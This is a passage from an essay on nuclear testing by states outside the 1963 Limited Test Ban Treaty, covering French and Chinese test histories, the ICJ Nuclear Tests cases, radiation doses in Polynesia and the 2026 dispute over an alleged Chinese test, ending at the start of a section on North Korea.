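The Soviets gave up the clause but kept a reservation. The next day their foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that if France went on testing, his government would have to examine the situation. This weakened his argument, made at the same meeting, against any withdrawal clause. Hailsham, a lawyer, replied that if the parties already had such circumstances in mind, they had better write them down. Harriman wanted a withdrawal clause mainly because of China, as he explained in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, and because the US Senate would expect one. Concerns about France and China, the two states expected to stay out, therefore both helped shape the "extraordinary events" wording in Article IV.

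On July 22 Gromyko reserved the right to make a formal statement about France, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. Harriman's *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* reports that Gromyko afterward privately called France a special case because it was already a nuclear power, although perhaps a "not very important one". Washington worried that a public Soviet warning would make matters worse. It told Harriman to ask the Russians not to comment if de Gaulle refused to sign, and to add that any Soviet statement about France would oblige the United States to make a similar one about China.

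### The offers of nuclear help

Before the Moscow talks opened, Kennedy had begun looking for a way to bring France into a test ban. On June 14 he had his ambassador in Paris, Charles Bohlen, tell the French foreign minister that if France joined, the Western powers would have to take account of its needs. Bohlen added, speaking only for himself, that this meant American help to make up for technical advances France would forgo. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange records that the minister found the reference to French needs interesting.

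Officials in Washington disagreed over whether to offer France nuclear help in return for signing the treaty. Supporters argued that de Gaulle would sign only if the Americans gave him the information he would otherwise get from testing, and that it was unfair to refuse France what the United States had given Britain. They also feared that French tests would give the Soviet Union an excuse to leave the treaty. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, disagreed with almost all of this in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*. He predicted that the Soviets valued the treaty too much to abandon it over a French bomb. He thought that American help for France would do more damage. China would press Moscow for the same help, West Germany would resent its permanent non-nuclear status, and other allies would conclude that the best way to handle the Americans and British "is to be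 beastly to them." Ball wrote that de Gaulle wanted a force he could use when French and American policy differed, so the United States had no interest in helping him build it.

Kennedy made the offer anyway, in deliberately vague terms. An earlier draft had included an offer to make "the necessary technical information" available for the French program. In the version that reached de Gaulle on July 25 (*Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*), Kennedy said only that the United States would "explore alternatives" that might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary, and asked de Gaulle not to decide early. Bohlen had complained about the text's "fuzziness," fearing that the French would hold it against the Americans if the help turned out to be limited. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that the president and his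 advisers chose to keep the wording vague.

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, also appealed to de Gaulle and offered cooperation. He was less free to provide it, because much of what British weapon designers knew came from the United States, and Britain could not share it without American consent.

De Gaulle refused four days after receiving Kennedy's letter. On August 1 Kennedy told reporters that he had received no other response. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reports that he hinted at nuclear help if France cooperated in NATO's nuclear defense. He also said that he recognized France as a nuclear power under American law, which allowed the government to share weapon information only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. A week later Ball (1963), in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, advised against trying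 again because de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions.

Kennedy was offering technology in exchange for some control over the French force, which de Gaulle was building so that nobody else would control it. Clearer wording probably could not have resolved that conflict, though an offer without conditions might have tempted de Gaulle.

In April 1964 the Johnson administration barred assistance to the French nuclear weapons program. President Nixon reversed the policy in the early 1970s and began to help in secret, first with missiles and later with warheads. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in *The Covert French Connection* (1989). French scientists described their work, and American experts told them whether they were on the right track. This method, called "negative guidance", was meant to stay within American law. The 1963 treaty's ban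 on helping with atmospheric tests was another reason for caution until France stopped conducting them. France already had its own hydrogen bomb when the help began, so Washington could no longer use such help to persuade France to sign the treaty.

### From the Sahara to the Pacific

The French government counts 210 tests, including 15 safety trials in Polynesia. In a safety trial, engineers set off a bomb's conventional explosives to check that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion. Lists that leave out these trials give 41 atmospheric tests in Polynesia instead of 46.

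| Site | Period | Environment | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reggane, Algeria | February 1960 – April 1961 | Atmosphere | 4 |
| In Ekker, Algeria | November 1961 – February 1966 | Underground | 13 |
| Moruroa and Fangataufa, Polynesia | July 1966 – September 1974 | Atmosphere | 46 |
| Moruroa and Fangataufa, Polynesia | June 1975 – July 1991 | Underground | 141 |
| Moruroa and Fangataufa, Polynesia | September 1995 – January 1996 | Underground | 6 |

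France exploded its first four bombs in the open desert near Reggane, despite protests from African governments. CVCE's *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle* (2012) records that de Gaulle reaffirmed on April 11, 1961 that the Saharan tests would continue, and the fourth bomb exploded two weeks later. France then moved its tests underground, into tunnels under a granite mountain at In Ekker.

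The tunnels did not always contain the explosions. On May 1, 1962, during a test called Béryl, the seal failed and a radioactive cloud escaped from the mountainside and passed over the official observers, who included two government ministers. Nine soldiers at a nearby post received doses of about 600 millisieverts. (A millisievert measures radiation dose by its likely harm to the body, and people receive an average of about 2.4 a year from natural sources.) Three more of the 13 tests at In Ekker leaked. Algeria became independent two months after Béryl, but the Évian Accords, which ended the war, let France use its Saharan bases for another five years. France was therefore still testing bombs under Algerian soil when Algeria signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

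### Why France went back to the atmosphere

In July 1966 France resumed atmospheric testing at Moruroa, an atoll about 1,200 kilometers southeast of Tahiti, and continued for eight years. No other country has returned to atmospheric testing for that long after moving its tests underground.

France had to leave the Sahara by 1967 and had few other places to test. A plan to test underground in Corsica had collapsed in 1960 after local protests. Engineers had not yet shown that an atoll, a ring of coral on top of an old volcano, could contain an explosion. Testing in the air was also quicker, and *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) notes that underground testing was more expensive.

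The hydrogen bomb was probably the most important reason. France exploded its first, the 2.6-megaton Canopus, under a balloon at Fangataufa in August 1968. Under the American containment rule, a device that large would have needed almost 1,700 meters of rock above it. France had never tested anything close to that size underground.

But many of the bombs that France exploded over the atolls were small enough to test underground, and from 1975 French engineers regularly tested devices of that size in shafts beneath the same two atolls. They could have drilled the shafts earlier if the government had accepted the delay and expense. The treaty would have required France to do so or give up the tests, but because France had not joined, it could wait until it had developed its hydrogen bomb and protests in the Pacific had made atmospheric testing more politically damaging.

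In the October 1963 circular, the foreign ministry had told diplomats to defend the program by stressing that it was no larger than Britain's had been and that the Australian town of Watson lay only about 100 kilometers from a British test site. The ministry also argued that France had every reason to be careful because 30,000 of its nationals lived in Polynesia, although the 1962 census had counted about 84,000 people there.

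### The Nuclear Tests cases

Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, on May 9, 1973. France had never joined the 1963 treaty, so they relied on general international law. Australia argued that every state had a duty not to test in the atmosphere, that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, and that closing off large areas of sea and air interfered with the freedom of the high seas. It asked the court to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful and order France to stop. New Zealand asked for a declaration that tests causing fallout violated its rights.

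France did not appear, replying that the court had no jurisdiction. France had accepted the court's authority in 1966, but with an exception for matters of national defense. The applicants also relied on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France considered defunct.

On June 22, 1973 the court voted 8 to 6 for an interim order that France avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia, New Zealand or certain Pacific islands until it decided the cases. France began its next series a month later. In January 1974 it withdrew its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, although that could not affect cases already under way, and that summer it held another series.

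French policy was already changing. On June 8, 1974, the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to move its tests underground once that summer's series was over. Giscard and his ministers repeated this several times in the following months, including at the United Nations.

On December 20, 1974 the court used these statements to end the cases, by 9 votes to 6. It held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even when no other state has offered anything in return or accepted the promise. It found that France had bound itself in this way to the world at large. The court reasoned that the applicants' real aim was to stop the tests, and that France's commitment met this aim and left nothing to decide.

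This solution was creative, but it has two weaknesses. First, the French statements were not very firm. The defense minister, for instance, had said that the government had done its best to ensure that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere, which sounds more like a report on policy than a legal promise. Second, as four judges argued in a joint dissent, Australia had asked for a ruling on whether the tests were lawful as well as for an end to them, and a promise to stop did not settle whether they were lawful.

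As a result, the court never decided whether it had jurisdiction, whether France had violated anyone's rights, or whether the ban on atmospheric tests had become customary international law and so bound states outside the 1963 treaty. But it left France with an obligation stricter in one respect than the treaty. Parties can leave the treaty on three months' notice, while the court said that France had not kept an arbitrary power to change its mind.

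The judges also wrote, in paragraph 63 of the New Zealand judgment, that New Zealand could ask them to examine the situation again if anything affected the basis of the ruling. New Zealand made that request on August 21, 1995, after President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of underground tests. It argued that the atolls might crack and release radioactivity into the ocean, and that France had a duty to assess the environmental risk before testing. It also argued that the 1974 case had been about contamination from any kind of test.

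The court rejected the request on September 22 by 12 votes to 3. It held that the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests, so underground tests could not affect its basis. The court did not address whether the tests were safe or lawful. New Zealand could not easily bring a new case, because France had withdrawn its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction more than twenty years earlier.

New Zealand had some reason to worry about the atolls. In July 1979 a device got stuck about halfway down its shaft at Moruroa. The engineers exploded it there, and part of the atoll's outer slope collapsed into the sea and caused a large wave. An international study that the IAEA published in 1998, at France's request, found several kilograms of plutonium in the lagoon sediments, mostly from atmospheric tests, and small leaks from the underground cavities. It concluded that neither was likely to harm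 health.

### Radiation doses in Polynesia

The atmospheric tests exposed the islanders to more radiation than the underground tests did. In 2006 the French Atomic Energy Commission, which had designed the bombs, reconstructed the doses from the six tests that had dropped the most fallout on inhabited islands. Its scientists combined measurements of air, soil, water and food made at the time with estimates of how much people breathed, ate and drank. Most of the calculated doses were a few millisieverts or less.

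Sébastien Philippe, Sonya Schoenberger and Nabil Ahmed reworked these calculations in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests in Polynesia* (2022), using military files that France declassified in 2013. They found that the official figures could be too low by a factor of two to ten. Some of the difference came from assumptions about daily life, such as whether people on the outer islands drank rainwater, which collects fallout directly.

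The cloud from the Centaure test of July 17, 1974, rose only about 5,200 meters instead of the expected 9,000, and lower winds carried it to Tahiti in less than two days. The authorities did not warn the population. In their most important result, Philippe and his colleagues simulated the cloud's path and estimated that about 110,000 people, some 90 percent of Polynesia's population, could have received more than one millisievert. Centaure's yield was only about four kilotons, so by the American rule for burial depth, a shaft of about 195 meters would have been deep enough to contain it.

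One millisievert is less than half of what an average person receives from natural sources in a year, so the added risk to each individual is small. But it is also a threshold in French compensation law. The law presumes that people with certain cancers who were in Polynesia during the tests are victims, but the state can refuse compensation by showing that their yearly dose was below one millisievert. If Philippe and his colleagues are right, the state could rarely show this for anyone who lived on Tahiti in 1974.

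Evidence that the tests caused illness is weaker. Florent de Vathaire and colleagues (2023) compared 395 Polynesians who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not. They used fallout records and interviews about childhood diet to estimate the radiation dose each person's thyroid absorbed, which averaged about five milligrays. They found no clear link between dose and cancer overall, though one appeared when they left out the smallest, least aggressive tumors. They attributed about 2.3 percent of the territory's thyroid cancers to the tests, or 29 cases over the population's lifetime, with a plausible range from 8 to 97. A study of one cancer can't settle the total harm, but these estimates give no sign of a very large hidden epidemic of thyroid cancer.

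When Philippe and his colleagues first released their findings in 2021, a junior defense minister denied that the state had lied. In July of that year, President Emmanuel Macron said in Tahiti that France owed Polynesia a debt, but he did not apologize. The Atomic Energy Commission stood by its estimates and in 2022 distributed a book in Polynesia defending them.

A committee of inquiry of the French National Assembly went further in June 2025. Its rapporteur, the Polynesian deputy Mereana Reid Arbelot, called on France to ask for forgiveness and to remove the one-millisievert threshold from the law. Without the threshold, the dispute over doses would matter much less for compensation, because claims would no longer depend on reconstructing what claimants ate and drank half a century ago.

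### The last tests and the treaties France did and did not join

Underground testing did not end the protests. In July 1985, French agents in Auckland harbor sank the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship preparing to sail to Moruroa, and killed a photographer on board. President François Mitterrand suspended testing in April 1992, although no treaty required it. His successor, Jacques Chirac, ended the moratorium in June 1995, announcing up to eight more tests to certify a new warhead and gather data for computer simulations that would replace testing.

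In the same announcement, Chirac promised to sign a complete ban. That August the French delegate at the disarmament talks in Geneva accepted Australia's proposed wording, which prohibited any nuclear explosion. This would rule out even the very small tests that the British, Russian and American militaries wanted to keep, according to The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last*. Greenpeace suspected that France was still keeping a loophole. France carried out six of the eight planned tests, the last on January 27, 1996, and Chirac declared an end to testing two days later. France signed the CTBT that September, ratified it on April 6, 1998, the same day as Britain, and dismantled its Pacific test site.

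France still has not acceded to the 1963 treaty. It probably sees no need to, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that it has come to abide by the terms without signing. However, the CTBT is not in force, so France's ratification currently obliges it mainly not to defeat that treaty's purpose. Its clearest binding commitment on testing is still the one the International Court of Justice found in Giscard's 1974 statements, which covers only atmospheric tests.

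## China: from refusal to today's accusations of secret tests

China rejected the Limited Test Ban Treaty on July 31, 1963, two days after de Gaulle did and more than a year before its own first nuclear test. Between October 1964 and July 1996 it carried out 45 tests at Lop Nur, a desert site in the western region of Xinjiang. It then declared a moratorium, which it says it has kept. In February 2026 the United States accused it of secretly exploding a nuclear device underground in June 2020.

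### The break with Moscow

China's objection to the treaty began as a quarrel with the Soviet Union. In October 1957 the Soviet government agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and to supply a sample atomic bomb. In June 1959, four years before the treaty was signed, it wrote to China that it would not send the bomb. One reason it gave was that Western governments might break off the test ban talks in Geneva if they learned of the help. Soviet advisers left China the following summer, and the Chinese named their bomb project 596 after the year and month of the letter.

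The timing of the test ban talks also insulted China. From July 5 to July 20, 1963, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow, trying to settle the dispute between the Chinese and Soviet communist parties. Those talks failed while Khrushchev, also in Moscow, was making quick progress with the Americans and the British.

### The charge of fraud

Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, ordered a report on the treaty from China's weapon scientists. Historians usually credit it to Zhu Guangya, a physicist who helped direct the bomb project. The scientists argued that the three powers had already done the atmospheric testing they needed and could keep improving their weapons underground, so the ban would mainly hold back countries that had not started testing. They advised China to refuse the treaty and to learn how to test underground. Chinese planners began that work before China's first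 nuclear test.

The government was much angrier in its public statement. It called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and accused the three powers of trying to preserve a nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet leaders of selling out their own people and their allies. It proposed instead that all heads of government meet to agree on destroying every nuclear weapon. As first steps, states would remove nuclear weapons from foreign soil, set up nuclear-free zones and end all tests, including underground ones. Like de Gaulle's plan for scrapping delivery systems, the proposal had no real chance of success, and China gave up nothing by making it because it had no nuclear weapons to destroy.

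The scientists' prediction was largely right. By the usual counts, the three original parties had carried out about 455 tests in the air, in space and under water by the time they signed. After signing, they carried out roughly 1,200 underground. They could no longer test weapons like the Soviet 50-megaton bomb of 1961, which were too large to test underground, but they kept developing new warheads for almost thirty years.

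"Fraud" is still too strong a word. The three governments did stop testing in the atmosphere, which was what had frightened the public. The treaty also left underground testing open to newcomers, and India, Pakistan and North Korea later held their first tests underground. By the American rule for burial depth, China's first bomb, at about 22 kilotons, would have needed some 340 meters of rock above it. Its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, at 3.3 megatons, would have been harder to test this way because it would have needed about 1,800 meters. Joining the treaty would probably have made the Chinese program slower and more expensive, but would not necessarily have ended it.

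The Chinese were also partly right about motives. In January 1963 Kennedy had told his advisers that the main point of a test ban was its effect on China.

### American and Soviet soundings

On July 15, 1963, as the Moscow talks opened, Kennedy cabled his negotiator, Averell Harriman, that even a small Chinese nuclear force could be very dangerous. He asked Harriman to find out how Khrushchev thought such a force could be limited or prevented, and whether he would take action himself or accept American action. Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. He was already losing the argument over who led the communist world, and joining Washington in an attack on China would have settled it against him.

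Proposals to attack China's nuclear program continued after Kennedy's death. Taiwan's leaders were still urging American airstrikes in April 1964, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*. In September, with a test clearly approaching, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, preferring to let the test happen. But they agreed to sound out the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about joint steps ranging from a warning to military action. Dobrynin replied that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted.

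Five years later, it was the Soviet Union that raised the possibility of attacking China's nuclear sites. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to such a strike. The Nixon administration did not encourage the idea, and in early September it said publicly that an escalation of the conflict would deeply concern it. China conducted its first underground test later that month.

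Neither superpower had been willing to act alone, and they never wanted to act at the same time. By 1969 it was also very late to act, because China already had a hydrogen bomb.

### Forty-five tests at Lop Nur

China exploded its first nuclear device on a tower at Lop Nur on October 16, 1964, two days after the Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev. In its announcement, the government called the test a blow against American "nuclear blackmail". The China Project notes that the government also repeated its 1963 proposal that all nuclear powers disarm.

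The program then moved very fast. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory, and on June 17, 1967, 32 months after the first test, a bomber dropped the 3.3-megaton hydrogen bomb. France took eight and a half years to get from its first nuclear test to a hydrogen bomb. Hui Zhang (2024), a scholar of the Chinese program, counts less than seven years from the start of hydrogen bomb research to the full-scale test, and describes physicists searching foreign newspapers for clues to how such a bomb worked.

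| Environment | Period | Tests | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | October 1964 – October 1980 | 23 | 4 megatons (November 1976) |
| Underground | September 1969 – October 1978 | 4 | Small compared with the tests in the air |
| Underground | October 1982 – July 1996 | 18 | 660 to 1,000 kilotons (May 1992) |

The two largest yields are those in Wikipedia's *Nuclear weapons of China*, and both are estimates.

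### Why China moved underground

For eleven years, China tested both in the atmosphere and underground, whereas France had more or less switched from one to the other. Most of China's tests were in the air, and its second underground test came six years after the first. China conducted the world's last atmospheric nuclear test on October 16, 1980, sixteen years to the day after its first.

China had several reasons to move its tests underground. Once France stopped in 1974, China was the only country still testing in the atmosphere, and its fallout was reaching other continents. After a test in September 1976, rain brought radioactive iodine down on Pennsylvania, and inspectors found it in milk. Other countries could also learn about a bomb's design from debris in the atmosphere. American aircraft had collected debris from the first Chinese bomb, and analysts were surprised to find that it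 used uranium rather than plutonium. Testing in a tunnel contains the debris and lets engineers place their instruments a few meters from the device.

The date probably has more to do with China no longer needing to test in the air, since those pressures had existed for years. By the end of 1976 it had exploded its biggest hydrogen bombs. The remaining work was to make warheads smaller and lighter, which required explosions small enough to conduct underground. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Zhang traces this effort up to 1996 and finds that China can build smaller, lighter warheads than some analysts had suggested.

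On March 21, 1986, Premier Zhao Ziyang told a rally in Beijing that China had not tested in the atmosphere for many years and would not do so again. China thus gave up atmospheric tests after it had finished with them and kept testing underground, as its scientists had accused the three powers of doing in 1963.

The pledge may nevertheless be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by similar public statements, and Zhao's words were at least as definite as those of the French ministers. No state has asked a court to rule on the pledge. If the same reasoning applies to it, China has an obligation close to the central one in the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and that obligation does not cover underground tests.

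### The test of May 21, 1992

China's largest underground test shows how little law applied to a state in its position. The Chinese tests from 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake and tsunami preparedness group in California. The test of May 21, 1992 was the largest of them. With the constants that seismologists use for Kazakhstan, the other old and solid test site in the region, a magnitude of 6.5 gives

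$$\log_{10}(\text{yield}) = \frac{6.5 - 4.45}{0.75} = 2.73$$

or about 540 kilotons. Published estimates are higher still. Foreign seismologists had no calibration explosion at Lop Nur, so none of these figures is exact, but the comparison with 150 kilotons is safe. A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would register about 6.1. For the Chinese test to have been within the limit, the rock at Lop Nur would have to transmit seismic waves much better than Kazakhstan's, which already transmits them very well.

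Had the United States exploded the same device in Nevada that day, it would have broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which had been in force for seventeen months. China broke nothing:

| Rule | Why it did not forbid the test |
|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | China was an outsider, and the treaty allows underground tests anyway |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | It bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, then Russia |
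| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | China had joined in March 1992, but as one of the five states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not ban their tests |
| Protocol to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty | China had ratified it in 1988, but it covers tests in the South Pacific |
| Zhao's pledge (1986) | It covered only the atmosphere |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | It did not exist yet |

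Joining the 1963 treaty would not have bound China to the 150-kiloton limit. That limit came from a separate agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which neither had designed for a third country to join.

China was more exposed politically. By the end of that September Russia, Britain, France and the United States had all stopped testing, and for the next three years only China continued. *The Lop Nor nuclear explosions of 10 June and 7 October 1994* (Mykkeltveit, Baadshaug and colleagues, 1994) describes Norwegian seismologists' recordings of two of its tests. The Chinese government was testing while it negotiated a complete ban, and it seems to have used the years before the ban to finish its warhead designs. It held its last declared test on July 29, 1996, announced a moratorium from the next day, and signed the CTBT in September, but has not ratified it.

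### The accusation of February 2026

American officials had voiced suspicions about Lop Nur for several years before they named a test. In August 2019 the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the department did not allege a violation. According to a review by SWP (2026), a German foreign policy institute, American compliance reports since 2019 have suggested that both China and Russia were probably testing in secret.

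Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, directly accused China of secret testing on February 6, 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to the official text, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), he said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and had been preparing for tests with intended yields in the hundreds of tons. He also said that China had used decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large cavity to muffle the tremor, because it knew that the tests violated its commitments. DiNanno did not give a yield for the 2020 test, although many reports applied the figure of hundreds of tons to it.

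Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence on February 17 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group in Washington. He said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". He declined to tell NPR whether the government had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

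Six days later he presented the case in Geneva, with details that Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) describes as newly declassified. This time he spoke more cautiously of "a probable explosion" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*).

The Chinese foreign ministry had called the claims in DiNanno's speech "outright lies", according to NPR (2026). On February 11 its spokesman, Lin Jian, said that they were groundless and that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, and he asked the United States to renew its commitment to the testing moratorium. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno cited that announcement immediately before accusing China. The suspicion of a pretext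 is therefore reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether China tested.

The charge concerns the CTBT and the moratorium. A contained underground test would not have breached the 1963 treaty even if China had belonged to it.

### What the instruments recorded

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide monitoring network from Vienna, owns the data behind the accusation. Its head, Robert Floyd, said on the day of DiNanno's speech that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* quotes his statement and adds that satellite images showed no sign of a test either.

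After Yeaw gave an exact time, CTBTO (2026) added that its instruments had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 Greenwich time. The network can reliably identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. Both events were far below that level, so the data could not show what caused them. Floyd's two statements are compatible because his organization does not call a tremor "consistent with" a test if it is too weak to classify.

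The coordinates in the second statement cast some doubt on the American account. They put the two events about 60 kilometers apart, and each roughly 100 kilometers from the area where China used to test underground, whereas Yeaw spoke of a single explosion at the test site. But locations based on such faint signals can be badly wrong, so the coordinates don't refute the American account.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. Its seismologists found strong compressional waves and comparatively weak shear waves. Explosions typically produce this pattern because they push outward in all directions, whereas in an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other. But an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station, and the seismologists had data from only one. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute a test.

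If the event was a nuclear explosion, its estimated yield depends almost entirely on the assumed cavity. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that an ordinary explosion of that magnitude would have a yield of perhaps tens of tons of TNT. In a 2012 report cited by Liang, the US National Academies of Sciences expected decoupling in hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, to reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, compared with 70 measured in the Mississippi salt dome. An explosion that appeared to be 20 tons could therefore have been 400 to 800 tons. This is consistent with the "hundreds of tons" in DiNanno's speech, but an analyst free to choose the cavity could match almost any faint tremor to some yield.

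Digging a cavity also leaves evidence. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, puts the radius needed for about one kiloton at 20 meters, which means digging out and disposing of more than 33,000 cubic meters of rock. A December 2025 satellite image of Lop Nur, published with Ashtakala's *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026), shows terraces of mined rock below the tunnel entrances. Analysts could use these terraces to estimate how much China has dug. An existing tunnel would be easier to use, but Kitov reports that long, narrow cavities weaken the seismic signal by a factor of only five to ten. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers miss.

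Kitov also used waveform cross-correlation to search the monitoring network's recordings for events that routine processing had missed. This method uses the signal from a known event as a template and searches the background noise for the same shape. It can detect signals about ten times weaker than the standard method can. With 76 templates, Kitov found 30 small events in the region over three days, 12 of them on June 22, and none stood out as a nuclear test. Two-thirds occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work.

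That result does not rule out a Chinese test. Kitov wrote before learning the exact time of the alleged test. His templates also seem to have come from a catalog that starts in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, and the method works best when the template comes from almost the same spot. Two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whom Liang cites, argued in 2020 that templates from past nuclear tests could reveal new tests at the same site with yields of only a few tons. A public search for a match at 9:18 on June 22 using such templates would be much more informative.

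An explosion also need not be nuclear. Mines routinely set off tens of tons of explosive, and weapon laboratories set off chemical explosives in tunnels at their own test sites. Even a perfect seismic record of an explosion at Lop Nur could not by itself show that the device was nuclear. The public evidence makes an explosion plausible, perhaps likely, but gives almost no indication of what exploded. No other government had confirmed the allegation when the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* that February.

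### What China could gain from small tests

China has a stronger technical motive to test than the United States. It is expanding its arsenal from about 600 warheads toward 1,000 by 2030, according to Pentagon figures reported by NPR. It also has data from only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand for the United States. Tong Zhao, who studies the Chinese program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested to NPR that China might want low-yield weapons for a limited war, or new warheads for hypersonic missiles. Zhao takes the accusation seriously, partly because of recent activity at Lop Nur, including new buildings and at least one new tunnel.

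The National Academies judged that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield fission devices. Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a country improve its designs and prove that compact weapons work. But if Zhang is right that China had already mastered compact warheads by 1996, it had less reason to risk secret tests.

For the same reason, a general return to testing would put Washington at a disadvantage, since Chinese designers would learn more from each new explosion than American ones would. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has held confidential talks with Beijing about China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a September Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

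### The tunnel explosion in Nevada

On September 30, 2026, American scientists set off a large chemical explosion in P Tunnel, at the old Nevada test site, to learn how to recognize a decoupled nuclear test. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced that the experiment was aimed especially at detecting the kind of test it says China conducted in 2020. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), also included China's earlier denial.

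The experiment was not a quick response to the accusation. It belongs to a series that the weapon laboratories had begun years before, and Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, set out the plan. The scientists explode the same charge, about 13.6 tonnes of high explosive, three times in the same mountain, and change only the space around it:

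- In October 2023 they packed the charge in sand, so that it pressed directly on the rock. Seismometers picked up the explosion at least 300 kilometers away.
- For 2026 they planned to put it in a hemispherical chamber with a radius of 11 meters, large enough for full decoupling.
- For 2027 they planned a chamber with a radius of 3.8 meters, for partial decoupling.

The September explosion was presumably the second of these, although NNSA did not identify it by name. Because the charge and the mountain are the same, any difference between the recordings should come from the chamber. Myers and colleagues also planned to put small amounts of traceable gas, including radioactive xenon, inside the explosive. Underground nuclear tests can leak xenon, so the tracer would show how quickly such gas seeps out and whether a decoupled explosion, which damages the rock less, holds it in better.

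The results should narrow the range of yields that a faint signal could represent, but they will be harder to apply to Lop Nur because P Tunnel runs through layers of volcanic ash, while China tested in granite and other hard rock. Seismologists will again have to correct for geology, as they did for Kazakhstan in the 1980s. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1988, China has never let foreign scientists measure one of its explosions on site.

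## North Korea: six underground tests answered by sanctions

North Korea also never joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but unlike France and China it had no weapons program to protect in 1963. It held its first nuclear test in October 2006 and its sixth and latest in September 2017, all underground at Punggye-ri, a mountain site in the northeast. The treaty allows underground tests, but the UN Security Council ordered North Korea to stop testing and imposed sanctions.

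### Joining and leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 North Korea was only starting to build a nuclear research center with Soviet help. The United States and Britain did not recognize its government, but it could have signed the treaty in Moscow, as East Germany did.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. After inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted, it gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it was leaving. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that period in 1993.

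Governments still disagree about whether that withdrawal was valid. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in September, the European Union calls on North Korea to return to compliance with the treaty. North Korea's diplomats in Vienna describe their country as a nuclear weapons state outside the treaty, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. North Korea has not signed the CTBT either.

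### What the instruments detected

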